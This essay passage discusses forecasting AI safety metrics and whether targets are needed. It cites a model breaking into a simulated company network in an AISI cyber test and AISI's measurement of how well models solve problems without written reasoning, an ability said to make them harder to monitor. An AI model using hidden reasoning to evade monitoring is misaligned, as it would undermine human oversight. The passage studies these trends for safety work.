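A forecast about a cyber test shows the advantage of naming a specific event. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The forecast was clearly wrong, and AISI learned that it had underestimated how fast these abilities were growing. Nobody will be able to learn as much from Anthropic's goal, whichever way it turns out. However, a break-in is easier to define than safety, because AISI could check whether a model had got into the network without asking how much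 harm that would cause.

### What a trend can do without a target

A trend without a target value is enough to guide a research programme, but not to decide on a release. Defenders of plain trends say that developers can learn from a falling attack success rate that their work is having an effect, and from a rate that has stopped falling that they should try something else. A trend can also mislead if use is growing faster than safeguards are improving.

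A change in a metric is harder to interpret when the trend itself is the standard. AISI measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol solves maths problems without writing down its reasoning, an ability that makes a model harder to monitor. The model managed problems of about 3.6 minutes, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5.5. AISI considered this favourable because it is below the trend line that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had estimated for the best public models. The result is good news about how fast the ability is growing, but the ability still grew. If monitoring became unreliable at five minutes, one more increase of the same proportion would pass that limit, whereas a limit of one hour would leave room for six.

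Trends also help to rank techniques, and ranking them by how well they work today requires no target value. A buyer choosing between the four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* can prefer the ones that cost the most to break without knowing how high a cost would make a model safe.

The choice of which technique to develop can depend on the target value. Suppose technique A lets 5% of attacks through and its rate halves every year, while technique B lets 20% through and its rate halves every six months. After two years, both let 1.25% through. A reaches a target of 2% in 1.3 years and B in 1.7, but B reaches a target of 0.1% in 3.8 years and A in 5.6. Even a research funder who knows both trends perfectly can't tell which technique will be ready sooner without knowing whether the target is above or below 1.25%.

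A forecaster who doesn't want to choose a target can publish a table with a date for each possible target, like the one for the invented red team. This is the best of the replies, and forecasters have little excuse for not doing it when a series is long enough to have a slope. The table separates the technical question of when a target will be met from the political question of which target to choose, so a regulator who accepts more harm than the forecaster would can read a different row. It needs a column for each plausible rate of growth in use, or the dates for stricter targets will be far too early.

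Some release decisions can be made from the table without agreeing on a target. If the developer with the 20% rate wants to release a model in six months, the rate will be about 10% by then. People who want 5% and people who want one in a million can agree that the safeguards won't be ready, even though their targets differ by a factor of 50,000. People need to agree on a target when the release date falls between the dates on which the rate would reach their different targets. In three years, for example, the rate would be about 0.3%, which is good enough for anyone who accepts 1% but not for anyone who insists on 0.1%.
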